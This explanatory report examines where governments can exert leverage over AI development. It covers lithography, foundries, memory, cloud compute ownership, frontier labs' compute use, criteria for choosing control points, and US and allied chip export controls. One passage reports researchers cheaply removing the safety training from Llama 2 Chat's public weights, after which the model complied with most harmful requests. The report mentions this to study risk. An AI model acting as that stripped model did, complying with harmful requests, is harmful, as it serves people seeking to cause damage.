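# Chipmakers, cloud providers and frontier labs compared as points of leverage for governing AI

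## The AI supply chain and the firms that dominate it

Developers train advanced AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips that run together in data centres for weeks or months. Very few companies can make these chips, and not many more can afford to buy and house so many. Governments therefore have two ways to influence the development of AI. They can regulate developers directly, for instance with a law on how to test a model before release, or they can act on a company that developers depend on, such as by requiring a chip seller to get an export licence or a cloud provider to identify its customers. Leverage is a government's ability to change what AI developers do in either of these ways.

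The supply chain has four layers: chipmaking equipment and fabrication, accelerators (chips built for AI calculations), cloud data centres, and the frontier labs that develop the most capable models. Different companies dominate each layer, and they fall under the jurisdiction of different governments.

### From lithography machine to lab

Accelerators are made by printing patterns on silicon wafers, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength makes small features harder to print. According to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. It sold 121 lithography systems in the third quarter of 2026, but only 17 were EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record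 $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Those 17 brought in €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. ASML expects demand to exceed its output in both 2027 and 2028.

The machines go to foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest, with 75% of pure-play foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to the market tracker Counterpoint Research. A rival tracker, TrendForce, put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), close to Counterpoint's 73% for the same months. IDC (2026) expects TSMC to have only 44% for the year, on a broader measure that also includes companies manufacturing their own non-memory chips. None of these figures separates AI accelerators from chips for phones or cars. Production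 of the most advanced processors is more concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, though this figure is based partly on research from 2021.

A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies supply essentially all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Both companies are South Korean, so the country's combined share changed little, from 79% to 83%. The Chinese memory maker CXMT does not appear in the HBM figures, although in the third quarter it held 9% of the wider DRAM market, which includes HBM, according to The Korea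 Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Advanced packaging, a separate step, joins the processor and memory into one working unit. TSMC does about 90% of it, according to Akimitsu. IDC reports that TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS, its packaging process for accelerators, to 125,000 wafers a month. A designer who found another foundry for the processor would probably still need TSMC for the packaging.

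Nvidia, the best-known company in the chain, designs accelerators but runs no foundry. It pays TSMC and the memory makers to produce them. Akimitsu reports that a single firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. That figure comes from analysts' estimates and fits poorly with the data in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, measures compute in H100-equivalents, or multiples of a widely used Nvidia chip, the H100. It estimates that Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, provide almost 4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of roughly 20 million. If TPUs provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, Nvidia cannot provide 86% of it. The higher figure may cover only chips on open sale, since Google has mostly kept its TPUs in its own data centres.

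Finished accelerators go to the owners of large data centres, often through a server manufacturer. The largest owners are the hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. They provided slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, according to company statements collected by Epoch AI. Installation then takes weeks to months.

Labs are at the end of the chain. OpenAI rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a newer company that specialises in AI data centres), and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division mostly use chips their parent companies own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the one major independent developer that owned most of its compute.

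### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, and roughly four fifths of that was in TPUs. The ranking by cloud revenue is different. In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon had 28% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. A regulator who used cloud revenue to identify the important owners of AI data centres would rank Google third and miss Meta, which has no cloud division.

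Use is harder to estimate than ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20% to 30% of the compute then in operation. The range is wide because nobody outside the industry knows how many of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. About 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two.

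Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives firmer estimates for each lab, with medians of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 0.62 million for xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI. These add up to 3.55 million, which is 22% of the larger operating total and just under 30% of the smaller. The labs' combined share is probably under 30%, but it would be closer to 38% if all three were near the top of their estimated ranges and installation was slow.

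These numbers are incomplete. Epoch AI doesn't count chips smuggled into China or the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so its figure for Chinese ownership, just over 5% of the total, is a minimum. It also omits the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it believes to be few, and does not track which countries the chips are in. A significant minority of the world's compute falls under "Other", with no full breakdown by owner. The H100-equivalent is also a simplification, because it compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic and ignores differences in memory and software that affect real work.

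The usage figures for OpenAI and Anthropic exclude the chips that cloud companies use to serve those labs' models to their own customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips could account for as much as another 5% of world compute. It is also unsure how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

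The estimates also stop at the end of 2025, and the market has changed since. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute during the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two labs that together start with 20% of world compute would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five if they quadrupled their supply every year while the world total tripled. As the leading labs' share of compute grows, a rule for those labs would cover more of the field.

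| Layer | Leading firms and latest shares | Home governments | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | International Business Times |
| Foundry (all chips) | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% of revenue, Q3 2026 | Taiwan, South Korea, China | Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18%, Q2 2026 | South Korea, United States | Counterpoint Research |
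| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90%, 2025 | Taiwan | Akimitsu |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, about 86% on a contestable estimate, 2025 | United States | Akimitsu |
| Cloud and data centres | Five hyperscalers, 71% of AI compute owned; Google alone about 25%, end of 2025 | United States | Epoch AI |
| Frontier labs | OpenAI 1.7m, Google DeepMind 1.6m, Anthropic 1.2m, Meta 1.0m, SpaceXAI 0.6m H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | United States, with Google DeepMind also under the United Kingdom | Epoch AI |

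The government of the country where a firm is headquartered has the most direct authority over it, but other governments may also have some. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States applies its export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, which gives it some control over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. A data centre is subject to the laws of both the country it is in and its owner's home country.

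### Training, inference and the size of a training run

Labs use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. In inference, they run the trained model to answer users' requests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, R&D took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

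The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Four quantities determine it:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP per second is a chip's maximum rated speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. The rest is lost largely while the chip waits for data from memory or from other chips.

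An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 trillion per second, or about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore take roughly 32,500 H100s for 90 days.

The same run could use 65,000 H100s for 45 days or 16,250 for 180. A cap on the number of chips therefore limits the size of a training run only if the run's length is also limited. A run on 32,500 H100s would also not stand out in a large fleet, since that is about 2% of what Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025.

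Some terms of the formula are also easier for outsiders to find than others. Anyone can look up a chip's peak speed, and sales records give some idea of how many chips a company has. Only the lab, and in some cases its cloud provider, knows how many chips a particular run used, for how long and how efficiently.

### What governments want from leverage

Governments want three things from leverage over AI: to see what developers are building, to decide who gets compute, and to enforce rules.

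Some of the missing information about chip holdings already exists in company records. Epoch AI has to infer Google's holdings from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and it can only guess how much of them DeepMind uses, but Google knows both figures. A government with the power to demand such records could close much of the gap, though it could not determine what a model can do from a count of chips.

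A supplier can decide who gets compute only if it can refuse customers and those customers have no ready alternative. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, so a company it refuses cannot buy one elsewhere, while a company that loses one cloud provider may find another.

Enforcement depends on the penalty for breaking a rule. A government can fine a lab or forbid its suppliers to serve it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so a government could impose the second penalty on them by giving orders to only a few cloud companies. Google DeepMind and its supplier belong to the same corporation, so a government would have to threaten Google itself.

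Which layer serves these aims best depends largely on whether the government wants to deny AI capability to a rival country or make a domestic developer safe. A rival's laboratories are outside the government's jurisdiction and have no reason to cooperate. Washington cannot order a laboratory in Beijing to report its training runs, but it can try to withhold something the laboratory needs and cannot get elsewhere, and the laboratory's intended use hardly matters. Denial therefore favours the early stages of the chain, where there are one or two suppliers. Many of those suppliers are Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean, so the policy relies on other governments. It is also slow, because withholding a lithography machine today affects chips that a foundry would have made over many years.

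In safety regulation, by contrast, the government usually wants domestic developers to keep building models, provided they test them, secure them against theft and report what goes wrong. Restricting accelerator sales does little to ensure that they meet these conditions, since the same chip works equally well for a careful training run and a reckless one. The lab holds the relevant information and employs the people who can act on it. Controls on compute can still help. For example, regulators could monitor compute use to detect large undeclared runs, or restrict a lab's access to compute if it ignores an order.

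A country may well need both safety laws and export controls, because neither can replace the other. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in a sample that Akimitsu draws from Epoch AI's data, and US organisations released 68. A safety law that covered only US developers would have applied to 41% of those models. Export controls may leave a Chinese lab with less compute, but they give it no reason to test its models more carefully.

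## Criteria for judging a point of control

Building an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms and people to combine them, and a government could in principle try to control any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the most practical choice. Several of the paper's nineteen authors, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI. In a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call it healthy to suspect a bias toward AI developers. But much of the argument depends on physical facts about chips that outsiders can check.

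### Compute compared with data and algorithms

Sastry and colleagues first argue that compute matters a great deal to the most capable models. The compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. They then argue that governments can control compute because it has four properties that other inputs lack or have to a lesser degree.

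Detectability is how easily an outsider can find a large AI project that nobody has reported. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 32,500 H100s that could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in 90 days would need about 41 megawatts, before cooling. That takes a large building, permits and a big grid connection, all of which are hard to keep secret. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though as of early 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. A satellite image can't show whether the machines in a building are training a model, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers.

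A resource is excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. Chips are excludable because a user must either possess them or rent them from someone who does, and the owner can disconnect a customer. Data and algorithms are excludable only while they stay secret. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Frontier labs now publish much less about their methods than they used to. This protects them from competitors, but a government still cannot take an algorithm back from someone who has learned it.

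Something is quantifiable if two people who measure it get the same number. Anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed and memory. The compute that went into a particular model is harder to measure, and in 2024 the methods were not yet fully standardised. Talent is even harder to measure. The nearest measures are citation statistics, which vary by field and favour older researchers.

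Supply chain concentration depends on how few firms can provide the resource and how long a newcomer would take to join them. Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with the dual-use nuclear goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer.

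The authors rate each input, and the finished model, as follows:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

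These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. For example, data and algorithms get a "medium" for excludability, presumably because companies keep much of what they have unpublished, although the paper describes both as hard to control after publication.

The ratings for trained models matter most for policy. A state that obtains a published bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, but a person who downloads published model weights (the trained parameters) avoids the cost of training. Controls on compute can affect who is able to make a model, but they have much less effect once its weights are public or stolen, since a single copy may need only a few dozen chips to run.

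### Durability, verifiability, evasion, precision and jurisdiction

A resource can have all four properties and still be a poor point of control. A government also needs to know how long its control will last, whether it can confirm compliance, how hard the control is to evade, who else the control would harm, and whose orders the supplier must obey.

Durability is the time until the target has an adequate substitute. It depends partly on how the government uses its power, because a refusal gives the target a reason to pay for an alternative. Sastry and colleagues expected restrictions on chip sales to strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain without US involvement, though they thought this would be extremely difficult.

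Verifiability is an outsider's ability to check that a firm or country is complying, rather than take its word for it. A data centre can be easy to detect, yet it can be almost impossible to verify that nobody is training a large model there. Inspectors who count chips may also see things the owner has good reason to keep secret. Nuclear inspectors have a partial solution in "information barriers", devices that confirm a fact about a warhead while revealing as little else as possible. Sastry and colleagues suggest similar methods might work for compute, but present this as a subject for research.

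A target that evades a control by getting the same thing another way may face extra expense, delay, worse performance and the risk of punishment. These drawbacks have to be large relative to what the target gains from evasion. A smuggler's markup that a university could not afford might be trivial to a company racing to train a frontier model.

A rule is precise when it does little harm to uses that nobody wants to restrict. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule that covers only them leaves nearly all computing unaffected. A rule can be narrower still if it applies only to very large purchases. Sastry and colleagues say that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of rented compute would have cost at least $100 million, though the assumptions they list (30% utilisation and $5.60 an hour for an H100) give about $520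 million. Few customers spend that much, but more will exceed any fixed threshold as the industry grows.

Jurisdiction is the legal power to give the supplier an order and punish disobedience. A government without it has to persuade one that has it.

A single layer can meet some criteria much better than others, as accelerators show. A cluster of 30,000 is easy to detect, but a crate of them is not, because chips emit no radiation for a port scanner to pick up. Sellers can refuse customers, each chip has a published speed, and Nvidia dominates sales on the open market. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia as a domestic company and claims authority over the foreign factories that make Nvidia's chips.

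Controls on accelerator sales do less well on the remaining criteria. An exporter's records can confirm the first buyer of a chip, but not where the chip is a year later. By early 2024, Chinese buyers facing US controls could try smuggling, use chips just below the legal limits or rent chips in foreign data centres, which may cost them little extra. Over time they could also link larger numbers of weaker chips or buy domestic ones. Precision is mixed, since a rule can easily tell an accelerator from a phone processor but can't tell a hospital's use of that accelerator from an army's. The controls are therefore better at raising a buyer's costs and delaying its work than at supervising what it does.

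### What a concentration index can and cannot show

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023, when they lowered the threshold from 2,500.

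Akimitsu calculates or collects the index for several parts of the AI supply chain, as of July 2026:

| Market | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

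The memory figure uses data from 2025, when the largest supplier had about 57% of the market. Squaring and adding Counterpoint Research's shares for the second quarter of 2026 (50%, 33% and 18%) gives 3,913, so the market has become slightly less concentrated.

Cloud scores low partly because Akimitsu uses shares of cloud revenue as a substitute for installed computing capacity. That revenue includes ordinary services such as storage and web hosting, and it leaves out chips that companies keep for their own work, such as Meta's. The revenue shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone give 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421 for the last quarter of 2025, which is very close to the published figure.

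However, a better count would not raise the index much. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute and the other four hyperscalers together own about 46%. The squares of the five shares add up to between about 1,150 and 1,700, depending on how the four divide their 46%. The index could therefore stay below the "highly concentrated" line even though a government could reach 71% of that compute with orders to five companies.

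Those five companies are all American, so counting the same compute by the owner's country gives an index of at least 71² = 5,041. The firm-level index helps judge whether a customer refused by one seller could turn to another. If a government can order all the sellers to refuse at once, the country-level index is more informative. Model development is also more concentrated by country than by organisation. Akimitsu reports an index of around 490 for organisations producing frontier models in 2025, while the counts of Chinese and American models for that year give about 4,000 by country.

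Concentration does not by itself amount to leverage. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal that some chips require, which gives a concentration index of 9,804, almost as high as for ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. But China's position looks much easier to erode. ASML's technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, whereas Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium dissolved in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production. The gallium monopoly also gives leverage to Beijing rather than Washington. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

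A supplier's power also depends on how much of the final product's cost its input represents. For a small change in price:

% rise in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × % rise in input price

If gallium were 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 50% rise in its price would add only 0.05% to the chip's cost, so a government that wanted to use gallium as leverage would have to withhold it. Compute, by contrast, is a large part of a frontier lab's costs, so a tax on accelerators could affect the lab's decisions even if the government never refused a sale.

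### The power to cut off and the power to observe

Political scientists have studied similar questions in finance and communications. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The idea comes from Farrell and Newman (2019), who observe in *Weaponized Interdependence* that many networks grow unevenly, so that most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut off adversaries, which they call the chokepoint effect, or collect information from the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect.

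Besides authority over the hub, the state needs domestic institutions that let it use that authority in the way it wants. Farrell and Newman test this on two cases. In international finance, banks arrange transfers through a messaging system called SWIFT. The United States and its allies had both the jurisdiction and the institutions to obtain SWIFT's data and have countries excluded from the system, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could compel the large American companies to hand over information without any ally's consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut another country out of the network.

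Farrell and Newman's distinction also applies well to AI chips, although their cases do not include them. Equipment and fabrication mainly offer the power to cut off supply. ASML knows where it delivered its machines, and TSMC knows which designs it manufactures, but neither can see which models somebody later trains on the chips. Accelerator sales are similar, though sellers have somewhat better records of their buyers. Refusing to supply a target at any of these stages also leaves it with the machines and chips it already has.

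Cloud companies can both monitor how customers use chips and cut off their access. According to Heim and colleagues, a data-centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses, which type, when, and how much internet traffic they generate. These records can help distinguish training from inference, since a cluster that serves users needs constant traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored nearby. The operator can also end a customer's access immediately, but this works only if other providers refuse the same customer. A government that can license chip exports may also have no legal power to demand a cloud company's usage records.

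Frontier labs are the best place to observe AI models because each lab knows the most about its own. A lab can also cut off users of its models, but it rarely supplies anything another lab needs for training.

Cutting off a developer's access to chips can make the developer harder to monitor. A foreign developer that rents chips from an American cloud provider leaves records with that company. If the US government orders the company to drop the developer, and the developer moves to a provider elsewhere, the government loses that source of information about the developer's work. It may still choose the cut-off, but it should weigh the lost information when deciding.

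International relations scholars disagree about how long such positions last. Farrell and Newman expect uneven networks to produce enduring imbalances of power. They contrast their view with that of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected the imbalances to shrink as others built connections that bypassed the hub. If Keohane and Nye's view holds for AI chips, a government will eventually lose its leverage and has to decide when to use it. The best time probably differs between layers, since a cloud provider is much easier to replace than an EUV machine.

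### Whether compute is a good proxy for risk

Even perfect control over compute would do little for safety if compute had little to do with danger. Critics generally object that compute-based rules regulate an input because it is easy to count, while the harm comes from what a model can do and who uses it. Sastry and colleagues concede much of this and call restrictions on access to compute a "blunt instrument".

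A model can be dangerous without being large. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, exceeded human performance with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 used. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but a specialised model of similar size might help someone design a pathogen. A compute threshold low enough to catch such a model would also catch many harmless ones. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with this by setting a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for most models and 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Because the two thresholds differed by a factor of a thousand, the regulator was in effect judging risk by subject matter and using compute to exclude the smallest projects.

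A model can also become more dangerous while its training compute hardly changes. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

The statistical link between compute and capability is also looser than it may appear. More compute reliably improves a language model's average accuracy at predicting the next word, but it is a less reliable guide to whether the model will acquire a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. After release, the harm depends on what people use the model for, so one answer to a criminal may do more damage than a million answers to students.

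The main reply is that regulators can still use compute to identify the developers most likely to produce something new. Efficiency gains make any given capability cheaper over time, but as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will come from the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. Before training starts, no one can test the model, but the developer already knows roughly how much compute it will use. A regulator can use that figure to decide which projects deserve close attention, then use tests of the finished model to decide what the developer must do.

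That reply is weaker where the risk depends on a fixed level of ability. A model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when better models exist, and each year more people can afford to train one. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls can only delay the spread of such abilities, and recommend using that time to build defences. They would also limit the controls to harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, exempt small-scale computing and review every threshold at least once a year.

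The objection has less force against export controls. A government that wants a rival to have less AI capability overall needs to know how much compute the rival has, how much it would otherwise have had, and what it could do with the difference, but not which of the rival's models are dangerous.

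## How controls on chipmaking equipment and foundries work

US export controls limit which machines Chinese foundries can buy and whose designs foreign foundries can manufacture. Because the leading foundry and many of the machines are abroad, both kinds of control depend heavily on the foreign direct product rule.

### Why lithography is hard to replace

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Other machines then etch away or add material according to that pattern, and the process repeats for dozens of layers. The finest pattern a single exposure can print depends on the light and the optics:

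smallest half-pitch = k<sub>1</sub> × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k<sub>1</sub> depends on the foundry's process and cannot fall below 0.25 in one exposure.

The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and a layer of water under the lens raises their aperture to 1.35. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33. If k<sub>1</sub> is 0.3 in both cases, the smallest half-pitch is about 43 nanometres for DUV and 12 for EUV. (Names such as "7-nanometre" refer to generations of manufacturing process, or nodes, and no longer match any measured feature.)

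EUV light is difficult to produce and direct. The machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that emits the right wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. A competitor to ASML would need to reproduce all of this and make it reliable enough to run in a factory day and night.

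A foundry without EUV can print features smaller than the DUV limit by patterning the same layer more than once. In one version, the DUV machine prints lines, a second tool coats their sides with a thin film, and a third removes the original lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, so the new pattern has twice as many lines at half the spacing. Doing this twice would reduce a half-pitch of 43 nanometres to about 11, close to what EUV can print in one exposure. Irregular shapes are harder, because the foundry has to split them across several exposures and align each one to within a few nanometres.

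The extra steps take time and spoil chips. For illustration, suppose a DUV machine can expose 280 wafers an hour. It can then finish only 70 an hour on a layer that needs four exposures. If each extra step ruined 0.5% of the chips, 30 extra steps would leave 0.995<sup>30</sup>, or 86%, of the chips that would otherwise have worked. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018, and China's SMIC later did the same. Withholding EUV therefore makes advanced chips scarcer and more expensive, but does not make them impossible to produce.

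Repeated patterning also requires more deposition and etching, which is one reason to control the tools for those steps too. In December 2024, the US added controls on 24 types of equipment and related items, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. These include tools for all the tasks below and for annealing, or heat treatment.

| Equipment | What it does | Main makers outside China |
|---|---|---|
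| Lithography | Prints the pattern | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan), without EUV |
| Deposition | Adds thin layers of material | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Etching | Removes material according to the pattern | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Metrology and inspection | Measures features and finds defects | KLA and Applied Materials (US); Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec (Japan) |
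| Ion implantation | Adds impurities that change how silicon conducts | Applied Materials and Axcelis (US) |
| Cleaning | Removes residue between steps | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) |

No country makes all the machines a foundry needs. If American companies alone stopped selling to a Chinese foundry, it could replace many of their machines with Japanese ones.

### The legal mechanism, step by step

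The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. It keeps a list of controlled products, each with a classification number. The number and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

BIS also controls end uses, because a list alone would miss ordinary equipment that helps an advanced factory. An exporter needs a licence for a wider range of goods if it knows, or has reason to know, that they will help make advanced chips in China. Friedman and O'Casey (2024) set out the definition of an advanced chip in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Logic chips, which include processors, count as advanced if they are made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or if they use non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying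 flat. Flash storage counts if it has at least 128 layers. DRAM counts if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS previously defined advanced DRAM by half-pitch, but manufacturers could raise density without crossing that threshold by rearranging or stacking the cells.

The Entity List adds restrictions on named organisations. For SMIC, BIS normally refuses licences for anything under US jurisdiction, but it considers applications case by case for goods used to make chips on older 200-millimetre wafers at plants built for that size. A listed company can try to get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS automatically extended them to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. After trade talks with China, it suspended this rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025,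 *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

BIS also restricts US persons, meaning American citizens, residents and companies. They need a licence to support certain chipmaking work in China, for example by arranging a shipment or servicing a machine, even when the equipment is outside US jurisdiction. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS adjusted these limits in October 2023 to avoid unduly preventing Americans from working for companies in closely allied countries.

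These controls don't necessarily cover a machine that a foreign company builds abroad with foreign staff. The United States has traditionally claimed jurisdiction over such a machine if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the foreign direct product rule can apply even to goods with no American content, if American technology, software or essential production equipment was used directly to make them.

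In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. One covers specified machines bound for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a longer list of equipment but applies only to transactions involving companies with a special designation on the Entity List, which 16 companies had at the time.

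Both versions also apply to a machine that contains a chip made with American equipment. Suppose a company in a country with no exemption designs and builds an etching machine, using a small control chip that a Taiwanese foundry made with an American deposition tool. If the etching machine is of a listed type and bound for China, the company needs a US licence, even though it bought nothing from the United States. Almost any modern machine contains a chip, and BIS considers American tools so common in foundries that exporters should treat the presence of any chip as a warning sign that the rule might apply.

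The claim does not cover exports that BIS has chosen to leave to other governments. Friedman and O'Casey describe an exemption for exports from listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, that belong to international export control agreements and can control the important equipment themselves. BIS also exempts exports from countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Neither exemption applies to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent.

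A similar bargain applies to lithography. BIS has removed the minimum share of American content for some lithography machines intended for advanced chip production, so any amount puts them under US jurisdiction. But the rule doesn't apply if the exporting country has put such machines on its own control list. An ally can therefore keep control of its exporters' licences by adopting rules that Washington would accept. The MATCH Act, proposed in Congress, would increase the pressure on allies to do so.

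The controls are also limited in practice because a Chinese toolmaker that sells only in China may have no American suppliers or customers to lose by disobeying, unlike ASML and Tokyo Electron.

### From the Dutch EUV refusal to the current rules

The Netherlands acted first, by leaving a licence unrenewed. ASML had permission to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but after American lobbying the Dutch government let the permission lapse in 2019. It has not approved a shipment to China since. The broader rules followed in stages:

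| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts equipment and American support for advanced chip factories in China |
| January 2023 | United States | Extends the controls to Macau |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines (those using water) |
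| October 2023 | United States | Announces controls on more equipment and revises its limits on US persons |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of two older immersion models that US rules had covered |
| December 2024 | United States | Adds 24 types of equipment and related items, two foreign direct product rules and 140 Entity List names |
| January 2025 | United States | Introduces the presumption about chips from foundries |
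| April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds more measuring and inspection equipment |
| November 2026 | United States | Narrows the ways to overcome that presumption |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it added Macau because goods sent there might be diverted to mainland China. Mondaq, by contrast, describes the October 2023 additions to the American list as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese rules, so the allies were by then influencing the list as well as following it.

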